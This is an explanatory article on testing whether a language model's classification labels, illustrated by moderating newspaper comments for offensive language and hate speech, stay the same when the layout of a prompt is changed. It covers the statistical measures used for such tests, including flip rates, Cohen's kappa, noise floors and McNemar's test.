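# Testing whether a language model's classifications survive changes of prompt layout

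## Classifying with a prompt, and which changes of layout should not matter

Text classification means sorting texts into categories fixed in advance, such as spam and not spam, or allowed and forbidden. For decades, programmers trained a separate program for each task on a large collection of texts that people had already labelled. With a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, someone can instead describe the categories in ordinary language and add the text to be classified. The model then writes back a label. Everything given to the model as input is called the prompt. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, which announces a model for this kind of work, developers can easily revise the policy that defines the categories because they supply it with the content instead of training the model on it.

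A prompt has to put its parts in some order, and people often choose it without much thought. Instructions can come before or after the texts, two questions can come in either order, and a list of comments can start with any of them. None of these choices affects whether a comment is hateful. If the label changes with the order, it depends on something besides the comment and the rules, and anyone acting on the label would want to know that.

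A *layout change* reorders or moves the parts of a prompt without changing the task, the definitions or the texts. *Invariance* means that a label stays the same under a given layout change. Testing for it does not require knowing the correct label, because the tester compares the model's answers under different layouts.

### The parts of a prompt

A local newspaper might use a language model to moderate the comments under an article about a new bus line. The right-hand column below, read from top to bottom, is a complete prompt.

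| Part | Text of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Instructions | You moderate the comment section of a local newspaper. Read each comment and answer two questions about it. |
| Codebook | Offensive: rude, insulting or vulgar. Hate speech: attacks or demeans people because they belong to a group, such as a nationality or a religion. An insult to one person for what he or she did is not hate speech. |
| Questions | Is the comment offensive? Is the comment hate speech? |
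| Permitted labels | OFFENSIVE or NOT OFFENSIVE; HATE or NOT HATE |
| Worked example | "Shut up, you clown." OFFENSIVE, NOT HATE |
| Items | 1) Finally. I have waited ten years for this bus. 2) Whoever drew this route is an idiot. 3) Keep foreigners off our buses. 4) Damn, the 7 a.m. one is full already. 5) Typical. They come here and ruin everything. 6) Does it stop at the hospital? |
| Output format | One line per comment: its number, then the two labels in the order of the questions. Nothing else. |

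The model should return six lines, and the second might be "2: OFFENSIVE, NOT HATE". Each comment is an *item*, the six together are a *batch*, and a comment's position in the batch is its *slot*. Comments 1 and 6 are easy to classify. Comment 4 contains a mild swear word aimed at nobody, and the label for comment 5 depends on who "they" are. Items like these two deserve the most attention.

The example follows the prompts in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026), in which seven language models labeled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, in some conditions six tweets at a time. The prompt opens with the definitions, followed by an instruction to label offensive language first and hate speech second, an example, and the numbered tweets.

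Outsiders tend to underrate the codebook. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, worked with codebooks that political scientists had written for human coders. Their format gives each category a label, a definition, clarifications of what it includes and excludes, and examples if the codebook has them. The codebook on political violence in Pakistan covers 12 categories in about 1,600 words, and one for party manifestos covers 142 in about 3,900. In the Pakistan codebook, a violent clash between two crowds is a riot, while a mob that attacks the police is a "violent political demonstration". The prompt must state such rules rather than rely on the model's general idea of a word. Halterman and Keith point out that one well-known project counts rallies in support of a person as protests and another expressly excludes them.

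Long codebooks are also a reason to put several items in one prompt. *Content moderation*, a customer guide from Claude's maker, Anthropic, estimates costs for 100-character posts, which are about 29 tokens each (a token is a word or piece of a word, and companies charge by the token). The Pakistan codebook is 2,083 tokens long, so a user who sends one post per prompt pays for about 70 times as many codebook tokens as post tokens. Putting 25 posts in each prompt reduces the codebook's share to about 83 tokens per post. The guide suggests batching posts to save money when moderation need not happen in real time, but warns that larger batches might slightly lower quality.

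Published prompts arrange these parts differently. Reiter and colleagues put the tweets last. Halterman and Keith give the instructions and the codebook, then the news report, then a reminder of the output format. Anthropic's sample prompts put the messages near the top and the list of unsafe categories below them. All of these orders are sensible, and nothing about moderating comments favours one over another.

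### How the model writes its labels

A language model processes text one token at a time, from left to right. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. One token is chosen and added, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. In decoder-only models, the kind discussed here, the computation at any point in the text can't use anything that comes later.

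If the newspaper puts the codebook after the comments, the model processes the comments before it has seen the codebook, though it can still use both when it writes the labels. The six comments need twelve labels, and each label becomes part of the input for those that follow. When the model writes the hate-speech label for comment 4, its input includes all six comments, even comments 5 and 6, and the seven labels it has already written.

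Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, write this down for a batch of *k* items with one question each:

p(y | x) = p(y₀ | x) · p(y₁ | x, y₀) · … · p(yₖ₋₁ | x, y₀, …, yₖ₋₂)

Here x stands for the texts of all the items, and y₀, y₁ and so on stand for the labels in the order the model writes them. Every factor contains the whole of x, so the text of comment 3 can influence the label of comment 5. Every factor after the first also contains earlier labels, so the *label* of comment 3 can influence the label of comment 5 too. The model's design therefore allows both influences, but the formula does not require either to be large.

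The way the software chooses the next token also matters. Suppose each label is a single token, and for comment 4 the model gives OFFENSIVE a probability of 0.55 and NOT OFFENSIVE 0.45. Under *greedy decoding*, the software always takes the most probable token, so it labels the comment offensive every time. Under *sampling*, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. It then labels the comment not offensive in about 45 runs out of 100, and two runs of the same prompt disagree almost half the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495). A setting called temperature controls this. A temperature of 0 amounts to greedy decoding, and 1 means sampling with the model's own probabilities. Anthropic's sample prompts set it to 0. Reiter and colleagues set it to 1 and ran every prompt three times, which let them see how much chance alone contributed.

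Greedy decoding does not make a model perfectly repeatable. Xie and Alanwar allow for numerical noise, which arises because servers process many requests at once. (This is also called batching, but it is unrelated to putting several comments in one prompt.) The rounding of very long sums can then differ between runs, which can change the label when two labels are nearly tied. Greedy decoding also hides how close the decision was. A layout change that moves the probability of OFFENSIVE from 0.55 to 0.45 reverses the label, while the same shift from 0.95 to 0.85 does not change the output.

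### Invariance as a relation

It is tempting to say that a model is invariant if its answer stays the same when the prompt changes. That is too loose, since there are plenty of changes after which the answer ought to differ. An invariance test needs a prompt, a transformation of the prompt, and an expected answer that follows from the old answer and the transformation. Write f(x) for the labels that the model returns for the prompt x, and T for the transformation. The test then checks whether

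f(T(x)) = T′(f(x))

where T′ is the rule that translates the old answer into the new arrangement. If the tester only moves the instructions, T′ does nothing. If the tester shuffles the comments, T′ carries each pair of labels along with its comment. Mathematicians would keep the word "invariance" for the case where T′ does nothing and call the rest equivariance. People who test language models rarely bother, because what should stay put is the label of a given comment for a given question, and that is the same idea in both cases.

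Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, replaced the answer letters A to D with numbers or symbols in some of their tests, and mapped every answer back to its original meaning before comparing. Without this translation, "1" and "A" would have counted as different answers even though they stood for the same option.

Xie and Alanwar define a stricter property for batches. A grader is *separable* if it gives an item the same label whatever the item's slot, whichever other items share the prompt, and whatever their order. Separability implies that shuffling a batch changes no labels, but it also requires that an item's label not depend on which other comments are in the batch.

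Some ways of prompting guarantee that certain layout changes cannot affect the classifications. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) contains a short proof of this for a method that scores each possible label in its own prompt. Reordering the labels only renumbers the prompts, so it cannot change the set of predicted labels. Likewise, if the newspaper used twelve separate prompts, one for each pairing of a comment with a question, there would be no order of comments or questions to change, but the newspaper would pay for the codebook twelve times.

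### Where the idea comes from

Long before language models, software engineers had to test many programs whose outputs could not easily be checked. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, used the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. Checking the result directly is about as hard as the original task, but one can run the program again with start and destination exchanged. If the two distances differ, there is a bug. Another of their examples closely resembles a layout change. A program that solves a system of linear equations should give the same solution after swapping two of the equations. A faulty program may not, because the new order can make it start the elimination from a different equation and expose an error that the old order hid.

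They also noted that the path test does not work for directed graphs, which are like towns with one-way streets. The way back may be longer than the way out, and a correct program will then return two different distances. Whether swapping the start and destination should leave the answer unchanged therefore depends on the graph.

Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, reduces the method to one line: if a certain relation holds between two inputs, then a certain relation must hold between the outputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, applied 36 such relations to three language models in about 560,000 tests. On average 18% of the tests failed, Terragni reports, but when the group went through 937 of the failures by hand, only about 62% were real. In others the transformation had changed the meaning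 by accident, or both outputs were acceptable. This is one reason to like layout changes as tests. They replace no words, so there is less room for an accidental change of meaning, and labels from a fixed list are easy to compare. (Whether two layouts are always equivalent is open to dispute all the same.)

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought these ideas to text classification with CheckList, a method for testing language software. An *invariance test* alters a text in a way that should preserve the label, such as replacing one place name with another in a tweet to an airline, and checks that the prediction stays the same. A *directional test* checks that the prediction changes in an expected way. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make its sentiment more positive. One of the invariance tests was in effect a layout change. It swapped the order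 of the questions given to two models that judge whether a pair of questions have the same meaning, and the verdict changed in 4.4% of cases for one model and 2.2% for the other. Halterman and Keith later adapted the approach to codebooks, with a test that reverses or shuffles the order of the categories.

Survey researchers use a similar design, called a *split-ballot experiment*. They divide the sample at random into two halves and give each half a different version of a question, as NORC's *An Alternative Approach to Testing Survey Questions* (2024) describes. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has routinely used such a design in its General Social Survey since 1988. In that survey, according to Smith's *Context Effects in the General Social Survey* (1988), three random groups of respondents receive partly different sets of questions, so a question they share appears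 among different questions. George Gallup also built such experiments into his polls, according to Gallup's *The Scientific Approach to Question Wording Differences*. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, drew on 548 of them from the Gallup company's telephone surveys to study the order of answer options.

In a split ballot, each person gets only one version of a question because they would remember it when answering the other, so researchers can only compare the two groups. A language model keeps nothing from one separate request to the next unless someone puts it in the prompt. The newspaper can therefore submit the same comment under both layouts and see which individual labels changed, including changes in opposite directions that would cancel out in a comparison of totals.

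### Three layout changes

For the bus-line comments, the first change is to *move the instructions*. The tester moves the instructions and the codebook from the top of the prompt to below the six comments, roughly where the categories appear in Anthropic's guide. Every sentence stays in the prompt, and the model should return the same twelve labels in the same order. Reordering the definitions within the codebook is the same kind of change.

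To *reverse the questions*, the tester asks about hate speech first and offensiveness second. The labels in the worked example have to be reversed too, or the prompt contradicts itself. The tester then compares the labels from the two layouts by question, not by position. Reversing the questions also changes the order in which the model generates its labels, so it now writes HATE or NOT HATE before it has labeled the comment offensive or not.

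The tester can also *shuffle the items*. Comment 5, about the people who "ruin everything", can move from behind comment 3, about foreigners, to the top of the list, so that the model labels it first. The comments can keep their old numbers or receive new ones, provided the tester knows which label belongs to which comment. Shuffling can also mean dividing all of a day's comments into new batches. This still counts as a rearrangement because the day's comments are the same overall, but it changes a comment's neighbours as well as its position, and Xie and Alanwar measure the two separately.

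Even this small prompt has 2,880 equivalent layouts, because the instructions can go in two places, the questions in two orders and the comments in 720. A batch of 25 comments can be ordered in more than 10²⁵ ways, and any test tries only a handful of the possible layouts.

### Changes of other kinds

Paraphrasing a prompt can change its meaning, a risk that layout changes mostly avoid. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had a language model replace words in exam questions with synonyms. In one question, the correct answer changed from "Hierarchy of needs", a famous theory in psychology, to "Ladder of necessities". Across 23 models, accuracy on that exam fell by an average of 7.72 percentage points after such substitutions, and by 1.64 points after changes to the grammar alone. Some of the larger drop may well come from changes in what the questions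 meant rather than from the models' sensitivity to wording. To guard against such changes, the method in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) has a second model estimate the probability that the old text implies the new one and the probability that the new implies the old, and scores the rewrite by the lower of the two.

Typing errors and irrelevant additions are another kind of change. Ribeiro and colleagues swapped neighbouring letters and appended random web addresses to tweets. A good classifier should tolerate both, but they add something new to the prompt, so a failure may mean only that the model handles noise badly. In everyday speech, "layout" would include spacing, capital letters and punctuation marks between fields. Kamal and colleagues treat these as a separate category from the order of options, and a *layout change* in the narrow sense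 does not include them either.

Some changes to a prompt alter the task itself. In an example from Anthropic's guide, the comment "It is a great time to invest in gold!" passes moderation when the prompt lists "Specialized Advice" among the unsafe categories without defining it. When the prompt defines that category as including financial advice, the model flags the comment. The definition changed the rules, so keeping the old label would have been an error.

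The *task design*, the full set of choices by which someone obtains labels, lies between these. Reiter and colleagues compared twelve designs. They asked the two questions together with offensiveness first, together with hate speech first, or in separate prompts; they put one tweet or six in each prompt; and they either requested a confidence score or did not. A researcher could defend any of the twelve, but only the switch between offensiveness first and hate speech first is a layout change. The other changes add or remove text, or ask for more, so a label that changes under them is evidence about the wider task design.

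### Hard cases

Anthropic's guide also has a prompt that rates messages from 0 (no risk) to 3 (high risk). "Reversing the scale" could mean printing the line for 3 first and the line for 0 last, while every number keeps its meaning. This is a layout change, so the same message should get the same number. It could also mean redefining the numbers so that 0 stands for high risk and 3 for no risk, in which case a 3 should become a 0 and a 2 should become a 1. This can still be a useful test, with T′ as the subtraction 3 − r. A tester who forgets the subtraction will count every consistent answer as a failure, because 3 − r never equals r on this scale. Any rule that acts on the rating, such as sending everything rated 2 or higher to a human, also needs to be reversed.

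If the newspaper's second question were "If so, which group is the target?", it would make no sense in first place, because "if so" would have nothing to refer to. Reversing the questions would break the prompt, and the tester would learn nothing useful from a changed label. The tester could rewrite the question to stand on its own, but that would change the wording as well as the order. The two questions in the running example do not have this problem. Their subjects are related, since most hate speech is also offensive, but that relation is the same whichever question comes first.

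Comment 5, "They come here and ruin everything", is harder. If the six comments come from unrelated parts of the site, it should get the same label in any position. But if they form a conversation and comment 5 replies to comment 3, "they" means foreigners, and the comment is far closer to hate speech than it would be as a reply to a remark about the city's planners. Shuffling the comments would then destroy information that a careful human moderator would use, so it makes sense to treat the whole conversation as one item and shuffle conversations.

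If a prompt instructs the model to pick the two worst of six comments, the result should depend on which comments are in the batch but not on their order. A rude remark may be among the worst two in a polite batch and not in a vicious one, so such a classifier cannot be separable in Xie and Alanwar's sense, nor should it be. Apart from ties, the model should still pick the same two comments however the tester arranges the six. The newspaper's prompt sets no such quota, and Anthropic's batch prompt has the model select "any number of violations that reasonably apply". Where the rules apply to each comment on its own, neither its position nor the other comments in the batch should affect its classification.

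## Measures of how many answers change

Suppose the newspaper classifies 200 comments twice, once with the codebook above the comments and once with it below, and 30 comments get a different hate-speech label the second time. Whether 30 is a lot depends partly on how rare hate speech is among the comments, and partly on how many labels would have changed if the prompt had stayed the same.

### Counting flips

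An item *flips* if its label differs between two conditions, whether or not either label is correct. The *flip rate* is the share of items that flip:

F = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[aᵢ ≠ bᵢ]

Here N is the number of items, aᵢ and bᵢ are the labels of item i under layouts A and B, and the term in brackets is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. For the newspaper, F = 30/200 = 0.15, and the agreement between the layouts is 1 − F = 0.85. The tester also needs a rule for answers that contain no permitted label, which could otherwise be counted as flips. A flip rate does not measure how much harm the changes did. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), two models each changed about 19.5% of their labels after the same kind of prompt edit, but accuracy fell by 6 points for one and 8 for the other.

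Testers who try more than two layouts often want a single figure. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, count an item as flipped if any of the conditions changes its label. Adding a condition can raise this "any change" rate but never lower it. If every comment has a 5% chance of departing from its usual label in each layout, independently of the others, two layouts give a rate of 9.5% and ten give 40%, even though the model is equally unstable in both tests.

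Wang and colleagues had ten models rate 200 sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 10.5% of its labels when they reversed the numbering, so that 1 stood for very positive instead of very negative. It changed 61.5% when they varied the position of the worked examples. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the second covers three positions (before the sentence, after it, and half on each side), which gives each label two chances to change instead of one. The extra chance can't explain the whole gap, because at least one of the two new positions must have changed at least 31% of the labels by itself for the total to reach 61.5%.

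An average over pairs avoids the problem. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 versions of a prompt, computed the agreement for each of the 190 pairs, and reported the mean and standard deviation. When GPT-4o mini sorted questions by the kind of answer they call for, the mean was about 0.71 and the standard deviation above 0.1, so some pairs of prompts agreed far better than others. Liu varied the wording and not the layout, but the same calculation works for layout.

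Some people report the *spread*, the difference between the best and worst versions. In the same test, accuracy ranged from 0.546 to 0.808, a spread of 26 points. The spread shows how much accuracy can depend on which prompt the tester happens to pick. However, it uses only the two most extreme versions, and like the "any change" rate, it never shrinks as the tester tries more versions. A spread in accuracy also requires true labels, and it can be zero even when many labels change, if as many become right as become wrong.

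For a newspaper that has to staff a moderation queue, the *change in the share flagged* may matter more than any of these. If g comments go from NOT HATE to HATE and l comments go the other way, the change is

Δ = (g − l) / N

If 30 of 200 items change labels, the flip rate is 15%, regardless of the direction of the changes. The share flagged rises by 10 percentage points if 25 items become flagged and 5 stop being flagged, but it stays the same if 15 change in each direction. Reiter and colleagues found that the share of tweets labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across their 84 combinations of model and task design, on the same 3,000 tweets.

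### Correcting for chance

If hate speech is rare, two layouts will agree on most comments even if their hate-speech labels have little to do with each other, because both label nearly everything NOT HATE. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement is pₒ, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two layouts' labels were independent but each layout kept its usual label rates. If the model labels a share h of the comments HATE under layout A and a share k under layout B, then pₑ = hk + (1 − h)(1 − k). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

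The newspaper's 30 flips fit both of the following cases.

| | Each layout flags half | Each layout flags a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| HATE under both layouts | 85 | 5 |
| HATE under A only | 15 | 15 |
| HATE under B only | 15 | 15 |
| HATE under neither | 85 | 165 |
| Observed agreement | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Expected agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.17 |

In the right-hand column, the calculation is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. The low value reflects real disagreement rather than a quirk of the formula, since layout B flags only 5 of the 20 comments that layout A flags. That should alarm anyone who cares about the flagged comments, and it can't be seen from the 85% agreement alone.

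Kappa can be undefined or unstable when a label is very rare. If the model labels every comment NOT HATE under both layouts, pₑ is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. If it labels nearly every comment NOT HATE under both, a change in one or two labels can change kappa substantially. Readers can calculate the flip rate, the change in share and kappa from the four counts in the table.

*Fleiss' kappa* handles three or more sets of labels. For each item, the tester calculates the share of label pairs that match. With three labels per item, the share is 1 if all three match and 1/3 if they split two to one. The mean of these shares, P̄, replaces the observed agreement, and the expected agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's overall share. If 170 of the 200 comments get the same label in three runs and 30 split two to one, P̄ is (170 + 10)/200, or 0.90. Kappa is then 0.80 if half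 of all the labels are HATE and 0.44 if a tenth are.

### Sensitivity and consistency

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed two measures for a model that classifies the same items under many versions of a prompt. Both start from p(y|x), the average probability, over all the versions, that the model gives item x the label y. Under greedy decoding each version yields one label, so p(y|x) is simply the share of versions that yield y. *Sensitivity* is the entropy of these shares, a standard measure of how mixed a distribution is, divided by its largest possible value:

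S(x) = − Σ_y p(y|x) · ln p(y|x) / ln C

C is the number of classes. Suppose the model labels the comment "Damn, the 7 a.m. one is full already" OFFENSIVE in 24 of 30 layouts. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the sensitivity is 0.72. Sensitivity ranges from 0, when every layout gives the same label, to 1, when the labels are evenly split. It rises steeply near zero, so a different label in just one of the 30 layouts already gives 0.21. An average sensitivity of 0.2 across a set of comments therefore does not mean that a fifth of the labels changed.

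*Consistency* compares two items, x and x′, that have the same true label:

C(x, x′) = 1 − ½ · Σ_y |p(y|x) − p(y|x′)|

If two comments are both hate speech, and the model labels one HATE in every layout and the other HATE in 40% of layouts, their consistency is 1 − ½(0.6 + 0.6), or 0.4. The tester averages this over all pairs of items in a class. Unlike sensitivity, consistency requires true labels, because the tester has to know which items belong to the same class.

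High consistency by itself is not a good sign. A model that picked labels at random would score close to 1 on both sensitivity and consistency, since every item would get the same even mix of labels. A model that labelled everything HATE would also have a consistency of 1, with a sensitivity of 0. Errica and colleagues tested four models on five classification tasks, with 30 phrasings of each task description, and found almost no correlation between the two measures (−0.03) after excluding cases with sensitivity below 0.05. Low sensitivity did not guarantee good answers either. With a simple prompt, Llama 3 had a sensitivity of 0.043 when it sorted scientific abstracts by field, and an F1 score (a measure of correctness, at most 1) of 0.627. Mixtral had a higher sensitivity, 0.195, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, but also a higher F1 score, 0.814.

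Sensitivity is most useful for finding the items that cause trouble. When Errica and colleagues ranked questions by Llama 3's sensitivity, the top ten were all about dates, such as "When did the Hindenberg crash?" (sensitivity 0.67). The right class was Number, but the prompt did not specify whether a date counts as a number. After they added a sentence specifying that it does, correct answers to these ten questions rose from 152 to 259 out of 300. They tested the fix on the same questions that had suggested it, which somewhat overstates its benefit, but the evidence is convincing that the model's answers varied where the codebook was incomplete.

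### Scores for single items

Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, also tried to identify which labels to distrust, using methods from survey research. Three Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, read the abstracts of 816 biomedical papers and classified each paper's main contribution as an interesting hypothesis, a technical advance or a new finding. Experts had labelled 645 of the papers as new findings, 109 as technical advances and 62 as interesting hypotheses.

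Li changed the prompt in three ways. In one test he shuffled the options under fixed letters, so that "New finding" might move from C to A. In another he kept each option's letter and changed only the order of the lines. In the third he asked what was *not* the main contribution, with pairs of categories as the options. This third test is not strictly a layout change, because it alters the wording and logic of the question. Between about 5% and 25% of the labels changed, depending on the model and the test. The smallest model changed 10.5% to 25.4% of its labels, while the largest averaged a little over 5%. Labels in the rarest category, interesting hypotheses, generally changed most often.

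Some of these flips would have changed a research result. With the 70-billion-parameter model's original labels, technical advances received significantly fewer citations than new findings. With the labels from the reversed question, the difference nearly disappeared (the coefficient went from −0.446 to −0.071).

To score individual papers, Li asked about each category in a separate prompt ("Is the main contribution of this paper 'Technical Advance'?") and took the model's probability of answering yes. He rescaled the three probabilities to sum to 1 and measured how far they were from an even split:

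R = Σᵢ pᵢ · ln( pᵢ / (1/k) )

where k is the number of categories. For one paper, on how Oregon ranked its health services, the smallest model's probabilities were 0.326, 0.337 and 0.337, so R was 0.00 and the label was close to a guess. For a paper on predators and prey, the largest model gave 0.117, 0.384 and 0.498. Its label, new finding, matched the experts', but R was only 0.13. Li treats scores of 0.36 or less as unreliable, which covers 45.8% of the papers for the smallest model, 9.7% for the middle one and 5.0% for the largest.

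The R-score is closely related to sensitivity. If S is the normalized entropy of the same probabilities, R equals (1 − S) · ln k. Errica and colleagues take the probabilities from the answers to many versions of a prompt, while Li takes them from the model's own confidence. Li's score therefore needs only one prompt per category, but it is indirect evidence about layout, because a model can be confident in three separate prompts and still favour whichever option comes first in a list. The rescaling also loses information, since three confident yeses and three confident noes both become an even split.

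The cut-off values do not apply to other numbers of categories either. Li calls a score of 0.7 or more highly reliable. With two categories, the score R cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69, so none of the newspaper's hate-speech labels could reach that cut-off.

### Reliability and stability

A label can change because the layout changed, or because the model does not always give the same answer to the same prompt. *Reliability* is agreement between repeated runs of one unchanged prompt, and *stability* is agreement between different layouts or designs. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, measure both with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. They ran each prompt 30 times on up to 500 texts, and separately compared sets of ten paraphrases. With GPT-3.5, most of their twelve tasks gave repeatable labels when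 the prompt stayed fixed. On several of them, including judging whether a tweet was for or against Donald Trump, agreement dropped below 0.8 or swung widely under fairly mild paraphrases. (They take 0.8 as a rough mark of good agreement, not as a pass mark.)

Reiter and colleagues found the same pattern in their set of tweets. The median Fleiss' kappa across three runs of the same model and design was 0.91. The median Cohen's kappa was 0.76 between different designs and 0.54 between a model and the majority of human raters. They compared designs using the most common label from the three runs, which removed some of the random variation, so these figures if anything understate the gap between runs and designs. However, most of the designs differ by more than layout.

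They also calculated the uncertainty in an estimate of the share of offensive tweets. With 3,000 tweets, sampling alone gives about ±1.5 percentage points. Variation between runs increases this to ±1.6, the choice of task design to ±11.1 and the choice of model to ±12.8. Running the same prompt again would reveal almost none of the added uncertainty.

### The noise floor

The flip rate between two runs of the same unchanged prompt is the *noise floor*. A layout change has to beat it before anyone can blame the layout. In the simplest calculation, the tester subtracts it:

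excess = (flip rate between layouts) − (flip rate between identical runs)

Greedy decoding lowers the floor, but not always to zero. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) gave a small Qwen model 3,380 exam questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, always with greedy decoding. Restarting the software changed 24.56% of the generated texts and flipped 1.38% of the answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Sending the same requests in a different order flipped 1.72%. When Rane switched to a mode that removes the numerical noise from processing requests together, every text came out identical, but the model ran about 4% slower. Most flips came from long mathematical derivations, where one changed word can change everything after it, so a task with one-word labels may well have a lower floor.

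One pair of runs is not enough to estimate the floor. Pairs of Rane's three restarts differed on between 25 and 62 questions. When he used the pair that differed least as the floor and tested the remaining restart against it, that restart failed even though its configuration had not changed. He recommends making at least three runs and comparing every pair. If three runs of the newspaper's original prompt differ on 6, 10 and 14 comments, the floor is 10 out of 200, or 5%. If the new layout differs from those runs on 28, 30 and 32 comments, its flip rate is 15% and the excess is 10 percentage points.

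When the model samples its answers, subtracting the disagreement between repeated runs of one layout (the floor) can miss a real layout effect. Suppose the model labels a comment HATE with probability p under layout A and q under layout B. Two runs of A disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and a run of A disagrees with a run of B with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). If p is 0.5 and q is 0.9, both equal 0.5, so the excess is zero even though the layout changed the probability by 0.4. Repeating both layouts and subtracting the average of their two floors fixes this. The excess for a comment is then (p − q)², here 0.16, which is zero only if the layout doesn't change the probability.

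### A harmless edit as the baseline

Running the same prompt again shows how many answers change by chance, but not whether a model reacts to a particular edit or to any edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, as a control, it changed 14.1%. Because the two rates are so close, the first is weak evidence of gender bias.

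They then re-examined an earlier study of medical advice, with 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of these, the edit had a larger effect than repeated sampling, but in 12 of the 14 the effect could not be distinguished from that of a paraphrase of similar size. Size matters because edits that change more of the text flip more answers. On one question, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of reworded tokens rose from 5% to 60%.

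The right baseline for a layout test depends on the claim. If the newspaper wants to know whether its labels depend on the codebook's position, the right comparison is repeated runs of the same prompt. A model that changes 14% of its labels after any harmless edit still fails this test, even though moving the codebook is no more disruptive than other edits. A claim that moving the codebook is *especially* disruptive requires comparison with a trivial edit, such as adding an irrelevant opening sentence. The two edits are hard to match in size, because moving a long codebook displaces thousands of tokens but replaces none.

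### Intervals and tests

A flip rate from 200 comments is an estimate, and the *Wilson interval* is a good way to express its uncertainty because it behaves well for rates near zero:

( F + z²/2N ± z · √( F(1 − F)/N + z²/4N² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/N )

With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, 30 flips out of 200 items give an interval from 10.7% to 20.6%. With no flips, the interval would be 0% to 1.9%, so an audit that has to rule out flip rates below 1.9% needs more than 200 items.

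Wang and colleagues computed this interval for ten models and three kinds of rearrangement under greedy decoding, and point out that all 30 intervals exclude zero. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a Wilson interval excludes zero whenever the sample contains at least one flip. They attribute every flip to the rearrangement because they assume greedy decoding is deterministic, but Rane's restarts contradict this. They also sent their requests through a service that could choose among providers. Still, their lowest flip rate was 8.5%, several times Rane's floor, so noise at the level of that floor would not explain their results.

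Their comparison at a temperature of 0.7 is more careful. For each sentence, they recorded whether the label changed between two runs of the same prompt and whether it changed when they reversed the scale. *McNemar's test* suits such pairs because it uses only the items on which the two records differ. Suppose 30 of the newspaper's comments flip between layouts and 10 between identical runs, with 4 doing both. Then 26 flip only between layouts and 6 only between identical runs. If the layout had no effect, each of these 32 comments would be equally likely to fall into either group, and 26 or more would flip only between layouts about 3 times in 10,000.

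Six of the ten models passed this test. GPT-5.4 changed 10.0% of its labels when the scale was reversed and 5.0% between identical runs (p = 0.022). DeepSeek V4 Flash changed 14.5% and 13.0% (p = 0.338). This result doesn't rule out position effects in DeepSeek, because they are hard to detect in 200 sentences when so many labels change between identical runs.

McNemar's test also works for the share flagged, with the comments that went from NOT HATE to HATE on one side and those that went the other way on the other. *Cochran's Q* extends it to three or more layouts:

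Q = (m − 1) · ( m ΣCⱼ² − T² ) / ( m T − ΣRᵢ² )

Here m is the number of layouts, Cⱼ the number of comments that layout j flags, Rᵢ the number of layouts that flag comment i, and T the total number of flags. Suppose three layouts flag 18, 22 and 32 comments. Ten comments get flags from all three layouts, 6 from two and 30 from only one. Then T is 72, ΣCⱼ² is 1,832, ΣRᵢ² is 144, and Q is 8.67. This exceeds 5.99, the threshold for three layouts at the 5% level, so the layouts differ in how many comments they flag. If each layout had flagged 24 comments, Q would be zero no matter how many individual labels had changed, so the test cannot replace a flip rate.

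### Items that share a prompt

All these intervals and tests treat the comments as independent. If the newspaper puts 25 comments in each prompt, they are not, because an early label can influence the later ones and flips may come in clumps. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error for paired comparisons of grouped items. Applied to flips, it amounts to

SE = (1/N) · √( Σ_c ( Σᵢ (dᵢ − F) )² )

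where dᵢ is 1 if item i flips and 0 otherwise. The inner sum runs over the items in batch c and the outer one over the batches. Suppose the 30 flips fall into eight batches as 12, 9, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The standard error is then 5.8 points, compared with 2.5 if one ignores the batches, and the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 26%. Even that is rough, because eight batches are very few. The correction can be just as large in practice: in a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found a standard error three times the naive one.

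The bootstrap is an alternative that needs no formula. The tester draws a new sample from the data at random, with replacement, computes the excess flip rate, and repeats this a thousand times or more to see how much the rate varies. Yang and colleagues use the same draw of items for the edit and the baseline, which keeps the pairs together. With batches, the tester has to draw whole batches, as in *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations. The tester also has to keep all runs of a comment together, because counting 200 comments in three runs as 600 comments makes the interval too narrow.

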